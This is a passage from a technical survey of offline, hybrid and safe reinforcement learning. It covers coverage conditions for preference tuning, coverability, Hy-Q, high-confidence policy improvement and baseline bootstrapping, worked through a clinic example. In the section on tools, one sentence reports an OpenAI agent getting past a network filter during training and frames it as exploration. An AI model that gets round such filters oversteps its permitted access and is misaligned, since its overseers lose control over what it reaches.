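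In the rare-answer example, DPO also makes every recorded answer less likely. Developers often see DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, which isn't always a sign of failure. Song and colleagues give a linear example with three answers whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data contain only the first two, and people prefer the second. If tuning raises the score by one unit from each answer to the next, the probabilities go from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. The third answer should become more likely if rewards really are linear in the features, but as with the 50 mg dose, we can't tell from the recorded answers whether they are.

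The χPO guarantee also assumes that a single reward function explains people's preferences, which rules out cycles such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Without this assumption, the goal is usually a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then insufficient, even with unlimited data and only two candidate preference models. Finding such a policy requires comparing it with other policies, which the data may not cover.

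### Faster rates for the penalized objective

The KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism, but it keeps the best policy stable when the estimated rewards are slightly wrong. The objective is also flat near its maximum, so the loss grows with the square of the error. For example, suppose the best policy gives two answers equally often and β = 0.1. Misjudging their reward difference by 0.01 lowers the objective by about 0.0001, and misjudging it by 0.02 lowers it by four times as much. The number of samples needed for a loss of ε can then grow as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε².

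Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove this rate for Q-learning, a method that updates its value estimates one recorded decision at a time. Up to logarithms, the sample size is of the order of

$$\frac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8 S A C}{\beta\,\epsilon},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy for the penalized objective. For H = 20 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about $10^{182}$. Adding pessimism removes it and replaces $H^8$ with $H^7$, so regularization alone achieves the fast rate but pessimism makes the bound far smaller.

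The theorem requires a table of states, so we can conclude little from it about whole texts. Hao and colleagues cite similar rates from 2025 and 2026 for contextual bandits and preference learning, which are closer to language model tuning. All these rates concern the penalized objective. Getting within ε of the best unpenalized reward generally requires shrinking β in proportion to ε. The 1/β in the bound then brings the sample size back to 1/ε², even if C stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove a 1/ε² bound for penalized objectives with general function classes under partial coverage.

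### Who wrote the recorded answers

Song and colleagues' main theorems, the χPO guarantee, and several fast-rate analyses for bandits assume that the reference model wrote the recorded answers. The best policy under the KL penalty then always has a finite coverage coefficient, because it never gives an answer that the reference model wouldn't. The coefficient may still be enormous, because this policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, which is 485 million for R = 1 and β = 0.05. With the mixed χ² penalty, the limit is about 21 for the same values.

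Developers often use preference data collected earlier from other models. The distance from the reference model then no longer measures coverage. Suppose the tuned model gives an answer 20% of the time and the reference model gives it 10% of the time, but the model that wrote the data gave it once in 100,000 times. The penalty for this answer is small because the tuned model is only twice as likely to give it as the reference model, even though it is 20,000 times as likely to give it as the model that wrote the data.

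Hao and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, allow different policies to supply the data and the reference, but coverage is still necessary. In Hao and colleagues' setting, the data must include every action that the reference policy might take in the states that the best penalized policy visits.

### Pretraining as a source of coverage

A reference model gets most of its range from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when this produces a model that covers good answers. They define the *coverage profile* of a model $\hat\pi$ for a distribution π as

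$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi(y)} \ge N\right].$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of answers from π that the model makes at least N times less likely than π does. A small $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is provably necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling to succeed. This method draws about N answers and keeps the one that scores highest on the task.

Pretraining usually aims to minimize prediction loss, which is closely related to the KL divergence between the text source and the model. But a model can have high KL divergence and still have good coverage. Suppose one answer appears once in 10,000 texts and is missing from a training set of 1,000. A model fitted only to the observed frequencies assigns it probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model covers 99.99% of the source.

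The KL divergence of a whole text can also grow with its length, but Chen and colleagues show that coverage need not depend on length. In a simple class of linear language models with d parameters, the model that best fits n training texts leaves an uncovered share of the order of d/n, up to logarithmic factors. With one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, coverage can depend on length again, but normalizing the size of the updates removes this dependence. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did.

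The argument that broad pretraining provides enough coverage in practice rests partly on experiments. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which best-of-N performance strongly indicated how well a model would do after reinforcement learning. DPO and χPO also performed almost equally at the standard setting, which suggests that a weak penalty can be enough for a short run on a familiar task.

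However, the theory assumes that the pretraining text contains good answers with reasonable probability. If 10% of the source's answers to a prompt are correct, the model can inherit that coverage, but next-token prediction gives no reason to expect coverage of a task that rarely appears in the text. Developers also generally can't measure the coverage profile, because they don't know the true probabilities of the text source. Distillation is an exception, because the source is a teacher model whose probabilities they can compute.

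An answer that the model can sample may also be missing from the labelled data. An answer with a probability of one in a million has a 95% chance of appearing in three million samples, but only an 18% chance of appearing in 100,000 labelled pairs. Sampling the answer is enough if a program can check it, as is the case for many mathematics problems. When only people can judge answers, the reward model has to extrapolate from the labelled answers to score any that are missing. Broad pretraining is therefore a stronger reason for confidence in tasks with a reliable grader than in tuning on fixed human preferences.

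### Writing text and acting through tools

Sampling new answers for a grader is a form of exploration, because the model tries answers with unknown scores. This is usually harmless, since a bad answer gets a low score and nobody acts on it. Jiang and Xie likewise consider online learning suitable for real tasks when interactions are cheap and low-stakes.

A model that sends emails, changes databases or runs commands on real systems can cause harm during training. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September 2026 was arguably exploring in this sense. The two kinds of exploration can overlap, for example when a grader runs a program that the model wrote.

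The coverage results for preference tuning concern text that a grader scores. Each step adds a token until the answer is complete, so the transitions are known. When the model calls a tool, the next state also depends on an outside system, and the transitions are no longer known. Learning from logs of tool calls is again a multi-step decision problem, so the earlier hardness results can apply.

Distance from the reference model is also a poor measure of danger here. A developer can compute the exact probability that the reference model would issue a command, but that probability doesn't measure the command's effect. For example, deleting a folder of temporary files may be routine in the recorded environment. If the same folder holds a customer's only copy of its data in a new environment, the penalty for deleting it is no larger.

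## What limited interaction with the environment adds

In the earlier two-armed example, about 25 more pulls of arm B would have shown the offline learner that B was better, and it would have avoided losing 0.25 on every later decision. New pulls can also help when B is bad. If ten pulls of B average 0.3, the learner can be fairly confident that it loses less than 0.05 per decision by staying with A.

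The old data keep the experiment small, because nobody has to pull arm A another 10,000 times. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) studies more generally how offline data can reduce the number of online samples that reinforcement learning needs.

When an episode involves many decisions, the learner also has to reach the part of the environment that its data doesn't cover. In the combination lock, changing the policy between episodes reduced the number of episodes needed from more than 21 million to about 90. In other environments, how much interaction helps depends on how many different states the policies can lead to.

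### Coverability

Coverability is the best all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and colleagues define it with a separate distribution $\mu_h$ for each step h:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} = \max_h \sum_{s,a} \max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The second expression adds up, over all state-action pairs, the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair. It equals the first for the following reason. If $\mu_h$ achieves a coefficient of C, no policy reaches a pair with probability above $C\mu_h(s,a)$, so the sum is at most C. Making $\mu_h$ proportional to the highest probabilities achieves a coefficient equal to the sum.

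At the clinic's second visit, no policy can have more than 80% of patients improved or more than 40% worse. Each figure counts twice because the policy can then give either drug, so the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.4. In the lock, a policy can be in only two states at any step after the first, the next state of the chain or the trap, and it can reach either with certainty.

| Environment | Coverability |
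|---|---|
| Clinic | 2.4 |
| Combination lock, 20 decisions, two actions | 4 |
| Complete tree, 30 decisions, two actions | 1.07 billion |

Xie and colleagues also prove that coverability doesn't increase when each state can produce many observations, provided each observation identifies its state. It also doesn't increase when the state includes irrelevant details that change regardless of the actions, such as the weather outside a hospital.

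### Exploring without knowing the best distribution

Low coverability makes online learning efficient even if the learner never sees the distribution that achieves this low coverability. Xie and colleagues prove this for GOLF, an existing algorithm. Before each episode, GOLF keeps the functions in F whose squared Bellman errors on past episodes are small, much as version-space pessimism does. It then picks the function with the highest starting value and runs its greedy policy for one episode. This is *optimism*, which Jiang and Xie describe as symmetric with pessimism because both rely on measuring uncertainty.

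If F is Bellman complete and returns lie between 0 and 1, then after T episodes, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$J(\pi^\star) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi_t) \lesssim H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\ln(TH|F|/\delta)\,\ln T}{T}}.$$

If coverability stays the same, doubling the horizon quadruples the required number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed logging policy in the two-action lock, going from 20 to 40 decisions multiplies the required number by about a million.

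The proof starts from the function $f_t$ that GOLF picks before episode t. With high probability, $Q^\star$ is among the functions GOLF kept, so the starting value of $f_t$ is at least the optimal return. The loss in that episode is then at most the amount by which $f_t$ overestimates the value of its greedy policy $\pi_t$. By the telescoping lemma, this amount is the sum of the average Bellman errors of $f_t$ under $\pi_t$. Since $f_t$ has small errors on the state-action pairs that earlier policies often visited, the loss can be large only if $\pi_t$ often visits pairs that they rarely visited.

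Coverability limits how often this can happen. Let μ be the best distribution for a given step, and call a pair *new* until the earlier policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to at least $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\mu(s,a)$. No single policy can add more than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\mu(s,a)$ to this total, so the total is at most twice that amount when the pair stops being new. Summed over all pairs, this is at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. In the two-action lock, new pairs can therefore add at most 8 times the largest return to the loss at each step, or 160 times over all 20 steps, however long learning continues. For the remaining pairs, earlier visits are frequent enough that small past errors bound the current loss. The algorithm doesn't need to find μ, which appears only in the proof.

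Weaker forms of coverage don't have the same effect. In every MDP, the optimal policy's own occupancy covers that policy perfectly, so knowing that such a distribution exists doesn't help predict how hard exploration is. Xie and colleagues also construct problems in which some distribution has a small coverage coefficient when coverage is measured through Bellman errors, but online learning still takes exponentially many episodes. They leave open whether realizability could replace completeness in their main result.

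The guarantee assumes that every action is safe to try. If a clinic's records covered only the standard drug, an optimistic learner would soon give the strong drug, because the records don't rule out that it works very well.

### Running the policy that the data do not cover

Fitted Q-iteration needs data that cover its own greedy policy $\pi_f$, which nobody knows in advance. A learner that may interact with the environment can run $\pi_f$ and collect the missing data.

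Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, built an algorithm on this idea, called Hy-Q. In each round it

1. runs the greedy policy of its current function and records one new tuple for each step,
2. adds these tuples to all the earlier ones,
3. refits the function by fitted Q-iteration on the offline and online data together.

Hy-Q neither penalizes uncertainty nor adds a bonus for exploring. If the current function is accurate along its own policy's path, that policy is nearly as good as any policy the offline data cover. If the function is inaccurate there, the new tuples help to correct it. This can happen only a limited number of times if the problem has low *bilinear rank*, a generalization of the Bellman rank described earlier.

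The other requirements are that F contains $Q^\star$ and is Bellman complete, and that the offline data cover a good policy. Song and colleagues measure this coverage with a relative of $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ that uses the ordinary Bellman update. If C is this coefficient for the optimal policy and d is the bilinear rank, the algorithm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{C\,V_{\max}^2\,H^3\,d\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

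samples in total, up to logarithms. In their analysis, half of these are new. For C = 2, H = 20, d = 10, a million functions and a loss of 5% of the maximum return with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.1 billion samples, so the theorem doesn't show that a small amount of interaction is enough. Its main advantage is computational, since Hy-Q needs only repeated least-squares regression, whereas general forms of optimism and pessimism require difficult searches over functions. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, show that conditions similar to low coverability can replace low rank in this kind of analysis.

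Filling a specific gap in the data can take much less interaction. Song and colleagues use a version of the earlier example with ties, in which going right leads to a choice between two actions, only one of which earns as much as going left. The data don't show which one, so an offline learner that goes right may choose the wrong action forever. Hy-Q makes this mistake only once, because the reward of 0 it receives rules out the wrong value function.

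Sometimes the new experience doesn't require a new action. In the 2026 lower bound by Liu, Snyder and Wei, the learner couldn't tell whether treatment u or v led to the better final state. Giving u and then z, both of which the doctors already use, while keeping track of the patient would settle this in one episode, because z gives a reward of 1 in one final state and 0 in the other. The example also meets Hy-Q's conditions, since its class of four functions makes the bilinear rank at most 4.

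Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, using three offline datasets of 100,000 tuples each. The first came entirely from an expert policy. In the second and third, 20% and 50% of the tuples came from a random policy instead. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for this game. Conservative Q-Learning failed on all three datasets, while copying the recorded actions worked reasonably well on the first two but failed on the third. These results support combining offline data with online interaction when some of the data are good, but they come from a video game, where failed episodes do no harm.

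How the learner moves from old data to new data also matters. Hy-Q uses the offline tuples throughout training, because a learner that gradually replaces them can forget what it learned from them. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports related problems in experiments, where algorithms designed for offline learning improved slowly with additional online data. It proposes limiting policy changes to prevent the policy from collapsing during online training, which would be serious for a hospital that had already replaced its doctors' policy.

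### Starting from a good reference policy

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, ask how much a learner gains from exploring when it also has a reference policy that covers the optimal policy with coefficient C*. It can run the reference policy and learn offline from the resulting records, or it can ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch. In an MDP with S states and A actions, and for small enough ε, these approaches need about

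$$\frac{H^3 S C^\star}{\epsilon^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes respectively, up to logarithms. Xie and colleagues prove that for C* ≥ 2, any algorithm needs at least the order of $H^3S\min\{C^\star,A\}/\epsilon^2$ episodes on some problem. In the worst case, therefore, no mixture of the two approaches does substantially better than the cheaper one.

The hard example consists of many independent choices among A actions. The reference policy picks uniformly from a subset of about C* actions that always includes the best one. The learner can therefore ignore the actions outside the subset, but it still has to try all those inside it equally carefully.

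With ten treatments and C* = 2, learning from the reference policy takes about a fifth as many episodes as exploring from scratch. Only the reference policy has to be safe to run, so a hospital could record more of what its doctors already do without giving any patient an experimental treatment. But choosing between the approaches requires knowing whether C* is smaller than A, and C* is hard to estimate. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that combining reference-policy data with exploration can still have provable statistical benefits in the tabular case. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only the worst problems with a given C*.

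Exploration helps more if the reference policy covers only the early part of an episode. Suppose it covers the first h steps with coefficient C. Xie and colleagues run the reference policy up to that point and explore only the remaining steps, then use more data from the reference policy to learn the early ones. This takes about

$$\frac{H^2 h S C + (H-h)^3 S A C^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. For H = 20, A = 10 and C = 2, the approaches compare as follows, in multiples of S/ε² and ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column assumes that the data collector acts uniformly at random after the covered steps and then learns offline.

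| Steps covered | Hybrid | Exploring from scratch | Offline only, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14,720 | 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 48,000 | 80,000 | 160 trillion |

With C = 4 and ten covered steps, the hybrid needs 176,000, more than exploring from scratch. With a poor reference policy, it can take a lot of interaction to reach the states where exploration should begin.

### Counting policies instead of patients

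A hospital that must approve each new policy may care more about the number of policies than the number of episodes. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen et al., 2022) defines a learner's *deployment complexity* as the number of policies it must run. Each deployment can collect a large batch of data, but the policy can't change until the batch is complete. For linear MDPs, the paper proves information-theoretic lower bounds on the number of deployments and gives algorithms that achieve the optimal deployment efficiency.

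The combination lock shows how this number can depend on the horizon and the number of features. With A actions, the lock is a linear MDP with A + 1 features at each step, one for each action in the chain and one for the trap. A lock with ten actions and 20 decisions therefore has 11 features at each of its 20 steps.

A deterministic policy follows the same path in every episode. If it includes a wrong action, every episode falls into the trap at the first one, so the whole batch rules out only one action at one step. With nine wrong actions at each of 20 steps, the learner needs 180 deployments in the worst case. In general, the worst case is (A−1)H deployments, which grows as the number of features times the horizon.

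A randomized policy can follow the known part of the combination and then guess. It guesses the next k actions correctly with probability $10^{-k}$, so a batch of N episodes typically reveals about $\log_{10} N$ more of them. With A actions instead of 10, the number of deployments is about $H/\log_{A} N$, which is still proportional to the horizon.

| Policies | Episodes per deployment | Deployments to find the combination |
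|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Any number | Up to 180 |
| Randomized | 1,000 | About 7 |
| Randomized | 1 million | About 4 |
| Randomized | $10^{20}$ | About 1 |

Using fewer deployments can cause more harm. Each deterministic policy could be run for just one episode, causing at most 180 failures in total, while seven randomized deployments of 1,000 episodes each would cause nearly 7,000 failures. Approving a randomized policy also means approving every sequence of actions it might take.

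### Never falling far below a baseline

Huang and colleagues suggest studying their problem with a safety constraint in future work. A common constraint requires that, at any time, the learner's expected total return be at least 1−α times what a baseline policy of known value $v_0$ would have earned over the same episodes.

A simple calculation shows how much this can slow learning. Suppose the expected return of an exploratory episode is never below $v_{\min}$. Each such episode can then fall short of the baseline by up to $v_0 - v_{\min}$, while every episode adds an allowance of $\alpha v_0$. The learner can always meet the constraint if the share of exploratory episodes stays at or below

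$$\frac{\alpha v_0}{v_0 - v_{\min}}.$$

In the clinic, the baseline policy gives every patient the standard drug at both visits and has a value of 0.68. The clinic wants to try the strong drug at the first visit and allows a 5% shortfall from the baseline, which is 0.034 per patient on average. If the strong drug made every patient worse, the standard drug at the second visit would still give a health score of 0.2, which is 0.48 below the baseline. The clinic can therefore try the strong drug on 0.034/0.48, or about 7%, of its patients, starting only after enough patients have received the baseline treatment.

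Suppose the clinic knows that 60% of patients improve on the standard drug. If 80% improve on the strong drug, trying it on about 46 patients is enough to show with 95% confidence that it works better. Under the constraint, the clinic needs about 650 patients in total to try it on 46. If the strong drug could reduce the health score to 0, the clinic could try it on only 5% of patients and would need 920. The extra patients receive their usual treatment, so the disadvantage to them is a delay in finding a better one. The clinic can speed up if early results rule out the worst outcomes.

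How the learner uses its limited episodes also matters. Suppose a useful experiment takes five unusual decisions in a row. A learner that tries the whole sequence in 7% of episodes will complete it about once every 14 episodes. If it instead makes each unusual decision independently with probability 7%, it will complete the sequence about once every 600,000 episodes.

This approach assumes that the baseline is safe, that its value is known, and that $v_{\min}$ is a valid limit on the expected harm. Unlike safe policy improvement from data alone, it exposes some patients to a treatment that the records can't evaluate. The constraint applies to the total return, so it allows severe harm to a few patients if the others do well enough. The approach also assumes that each episode starts afresh. If an exploratory action destroys the only robot or deletes the only copy of a database, later episodes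 can't make up for the loss.

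## How much exploration risk a fixed dataset removes

The case for offline learning in dangerous settings looks simple: an algorithm that takes no actions while it learns can't hurt anyone. But people had to act to produce the data, and the learned policy will act once someone deploys it. The claim that offline learning avoids exploration risk therefore depends on five premises:

1. Training involves no harmful actions.
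2. Collecting the data was safe.
3. The data cover a policy worth having.
4. The learned policy stays where the data are informative.
5. Someone can confirm the policy's value before using it.

Offline training by definition involves no new interaction with the environment, but safe collection and good coverage are assumptions about the data. Whether the learned policy stays near the data, and whether anyone can confirm its value, depends on the algorithm and the problem.

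### Where the harm falls

Untried actions can cause harm during data collection, training, or the policy's first deployment. A learner that avoids all untried actions never discovers any benefits they might have.

Suppose the clinic knows the best drug for every patient at the second visit but has only given the standard drug at the first. Starting with the standard drug gives a health score of 0.80 per patient. Starting with the strong drug gives 0.90 if it works as in the original example, but 0.50 if it makes every new patient worse. The table shows the total health score that each of three plans would lose over the next 10,000 patients, compared with always starting with the better drug.

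| Plan | Loss if the strong drug is better | Loss if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the strong drug | 1,000, as forgone benefit | 0 |
| Give it to everyone, with no data | 0 | 3,000, at deployment |
| Try it on 100 patients, then decide | 0 | 30, during data collection |

Training harms nobody under any plan. The trial has the smallest worst-case loss by far, but all of that loss falls on the 100 patients in the experiment. An offline learner that later receives the trial's records does no exploring of its own, because the exploration already took place on those patients.

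### Which premises hold

Training on a fixed dataset is harmless, but much so-called offline training also uses the real environment. Ni and colleagues, for example, chose their settings by running trained policies in it. Each such run deploys an untested policy for the first time. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call choosing settings from offline data alone a difficult open question.

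No algorithm can change how safely its data were collected. Collecting ordinary hospital records adds no new risk, since the doctors would have made the same decisions anyway, but deliberate randomization does. Jiang and Xie note that companies often add a little randomness to systems that make one decision at a time, so that the data can be used to evaluate other policies. If a system with two options chooses at random 10% of the time, each option has a probability of at least 5%, and no importance weight exceeds 20. This does little harm when the options are news articles. Over twenty treatment decisions, the same amount of randomization would mean choosing a tenth of all treatments at random, and the weights could still be as large as $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$.

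Good coverage is harder to get when data collection has to be safe. Cheng and colleagues observe that in risky settings, only policies that already meet a standard of performance or safety may collect data. Such policies exclude many of the actions needed for wide coverage. The learner can then hope to match the policies that collected the data, but it can do much better only if the data includes better actions.

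Pessimism keeps the learned policy where the data are informative, but only if its uncertainty measure is valid and the function class is suitable. In the example by Liu and colleagues, even a nearly exact optimal value function was not enough.

Confirming a policy's value in advance is realistic when episodes are short and the logging policy was random. It was not realistic for the sepsis policy, because only 25 patients in the test set had received treatments that matched it.

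### Avoiding the unknown and knowing the harm

A pessimistic learner may avoid recommending a strong drug for two reasons. In one clinic, nobody has ever given the drug, so its lowest plausible value is very low. In another, doctors gave it to 100 patients, and all of them got worse. The recommendation is the same in both clinics, but the learner has evidence of harm only in the second.

Safety by avoidance doesn't require any patient to be harmed first, but it fails if the learner can't recognize what is unfamiliar. In the dosing example, the pessimistic learner ended up prescribing an untried dose of 50 mg. Avoidance also doesn't help once something has gone wrong, as with the stalled pump, whose controller needed records of how to restart it. Safety by knowledge has neither weakness for the harms on record, but someone had to suffer those harms for the dataset to include them.

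Avoiding actions that the data covers poorly also means avoiding good ones along with bad ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) compared several learners on a small grid with a reward in one corner. One learner, which maximized its return in the worst model consistent with the data, often learned to stay near the centre, where the data was most plentiful, and never went for the reward. Another subtracted a penalty for rarely recorded actions. It did very well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.002 or below it behaved like a learner with no penalty, and at 0.004 or above it also tended to ignore the reward.

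### Testing a policy before using it

The most direct way to limit harm at first deployment is to reject any policy that can't pass a statistical test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed a procedure for this. The user chooses a minimum average return and an error probability δ. The procedure then

1. puts a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set,
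2. searches for one candidate policy that looks good on the training set and seems likely to pass the test,
3. uses the importance-weighted returns in the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return,
4. returns the candidate if this bound is at least the required minimum, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy whose average return is below the minimum is at most δ. The algorithm tests only one candidate policy, because testing two at δ = 5% each could raise the chance of a false pass to 10%.

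Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. The first is an inequality from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of weighted returns. The others are a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data. These give tighter bounds but rely on approximations that can be wrong for small samples, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting procedure only "semi-safe". They compared the three methods in 100,000 trials on simulated data with occasional very large values, allowing a 5% error rate. The inequality produced no errors, which shows how conservative it is. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%, and the t-test's rose towards 5% as the samples grew.

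In the clinic, doctors who toss a coin at both visits average 0.70, and the best policy averages 0.90. If the required minimum is 0.70, the best policy has about an even chance of passing with 780 test patients under the inequality, or with 180 under the t-test. With twenty visits per patient, the weights are so large that the procedure will almost always return no solution.

Like all importance sampling, the test works without a function class or the Markov condition. But it needs the logging policy's action probabilities, and the environment must not change between collection and deployment. Its guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Thomas and colleagues proposed running the procedure again as new data arrive, and *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit on the chance of an error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, which is 50% for δ =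 5% and ten rounds.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues build the caution into the learning algorithm, which counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If a pair appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the learned policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the existing policy, called the baseline. The algorithm then fits a model to the data and, in each state, gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least $N_\wedge$ times.

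In the earlier clinic records, only three of 400 tuples came from worse patients who received the standard drug. If those three patients did well, an ordinary learner would give every worse patient the standard drug and earn 0.84. With $N_\wedge$ = 10, the learner instead copies the doctors, who gave that drug to 5% of worse patients, and gives the strong drug to the other 95%. This earns 0.897 rather than the possible 0.90 because the learner also copies the doctors' mistakes. A variant lets the learner choose rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often. This variant has no safety theorem, but it was usually safer than the original in experiments.

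The theorem for the main algorithm states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is the policy's advantage over the baseline in the fitted model. The grid has 25 states and four actions. For γ = 0.95, δ = 5% and $N_\wedge$ = 20, the first term is more than 100 times the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 5% of the largest return would take about 130 million records of every pair that the learner may change.

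The evidence for useful thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets per setting and averaged the results of the worst 1% of training runs. On the grid, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. An ordinary learner beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs fell far below it, sometimes even with very large datasets. This happened because a very large dataset may still contain only one or two examples of an action the baseline rarely takes. With $N_\wedge$ = 20, the new algorithm stayed safe and came close to optimal on large datasets.

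Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 50 states. When the baseline was poor, the ordinary learner improved on it safely, and the copying algorithms were too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was near optimal, which is closer to the situation in a hospital with competent doctors, only the copying algorithms avoided large losses in their worst runs.

On a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. A neural network version of the copying method improved the average score, and with $N_\wedge$ of at least 8 it also improved the score of the worst 10%. The worst-10% scores are averages over bad training runs, so they don't show how often a learned policy causes a disaster in a single episode.

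A hospital rarely has its doctors' policy written down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate this baseline policy from the data and prove that a safety guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the sharp threshold with a limit on policy changes that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the learner can take some risk on uncertain actions while keeping a guarantee.

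### Pessimism relative to the doctors

Ordinary pessimism can do worse than the logging policy when the logging policy's value is uncertain. Suppose earlier trials have established that treatment Y is worth 0.45, while a hospital's few records of its usual treatment, X, are consistent with any value from 0.40 to 0.80. Pessimism picks Y because 0.45 exceeds X's lower bound of 0.40. If X is actually worth 0.70, switching to Y loses 0.25 per patient.

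*Relative pessimism* compares policies by their worst-case difference from the logging policy. The worst case for Y is 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35. X is the logging policy, so its difference is always zero, and the hospital keeps X.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for general function classes. For a policy π and a value function f, let

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big],$$

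which is the average advantage, according to f, of π's action over the recorded one. For each π, a *critic* picks the function $f^\pi$ in F that minimizes

$$L(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big],$$

where β ≥ 0 is a setting. The critic thus looks for a value function that fits the data reasonably well and makes π look bad compared with the logging policy. The learner returns the policy with the highest $L(\pi, f^\pi)$.

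This policy is at least as good as the logging policy for every β. For the true value function $Q^\pi$, the Bellman error is zero and L equals $(1-\gamma)(J(\pi) - J(\pi_D))$. Since $Q^\pi$ is one of the critic's candidates, the minimum of the critic's objective is at most this value, and so is $L(\pi, f^\pi)$. For the logging policy, L is zero for every critic. The maximum of $L(\pi, f^\pi)$ over policies is therefore at least zero, and so is the chosen policy's true improvement over the logging policy.

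The proof requires that F contain the value function of every candidate policy and that the logging policy be one of the candidates. It needs neither Bellman completeness nor coverage of any other policy. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern finding a near-optimal policy, because here the learner only has to perform as well as the logging policy. But the result assumes unlimited data and exact optimization. With finite data and β above zero, estimating the Bellman error again requires approximate completeness.

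At β = 0 the critic does not use rewards, and with a rich enough critic class the method resembles imitation. With a well-chosen β, the learned policy can also compete with the best policy that the data cover. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising β gradually from zero and testing each policy in the real environment, since in theory none should be worse than the logging policy. On one simulated task, the method beat the logging policy for β anywhere from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

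Jiang and Xie describe a version by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) that uses models of the environment and any chosen reference policy. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data about as well as the best one, then maximizes the smallest value of $J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over these models. The reference policy scores zero under every model, so the learned policy is never worse than the reference if the true model is among those kept. Competing with another covered policy also requires the data to cover the reference policy.

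Neural network implementations weaken these guarantees. Jiang and Xie point out that the practical version of Cheng and colleagues' approach trains its value function with ordinary Bellman-style updates. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, these updates determine the values of later steps before those of earlier ones, so pessimism about the start of an episode has little effect on the later values.

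### Rare catastrophes

All these guarantees concern average return. Suppose a new policy raises the health score of nearly every patient by 0.01 but kills one in 200, each of whom would otherwise have scored 0.7. The deaths lower the average by about 0.0035, which is less than the other patients' gains raise it, so the policy is better on average and satisfies every guarantee above. Giving a death a reward of −1,000 would make the average sensitive to it. But $V_{\max}$ would then be about 1,000 times as large, and since the sample sizes in most of the bounds grow with $V_{\max}^2$, they would be about a million times as large.

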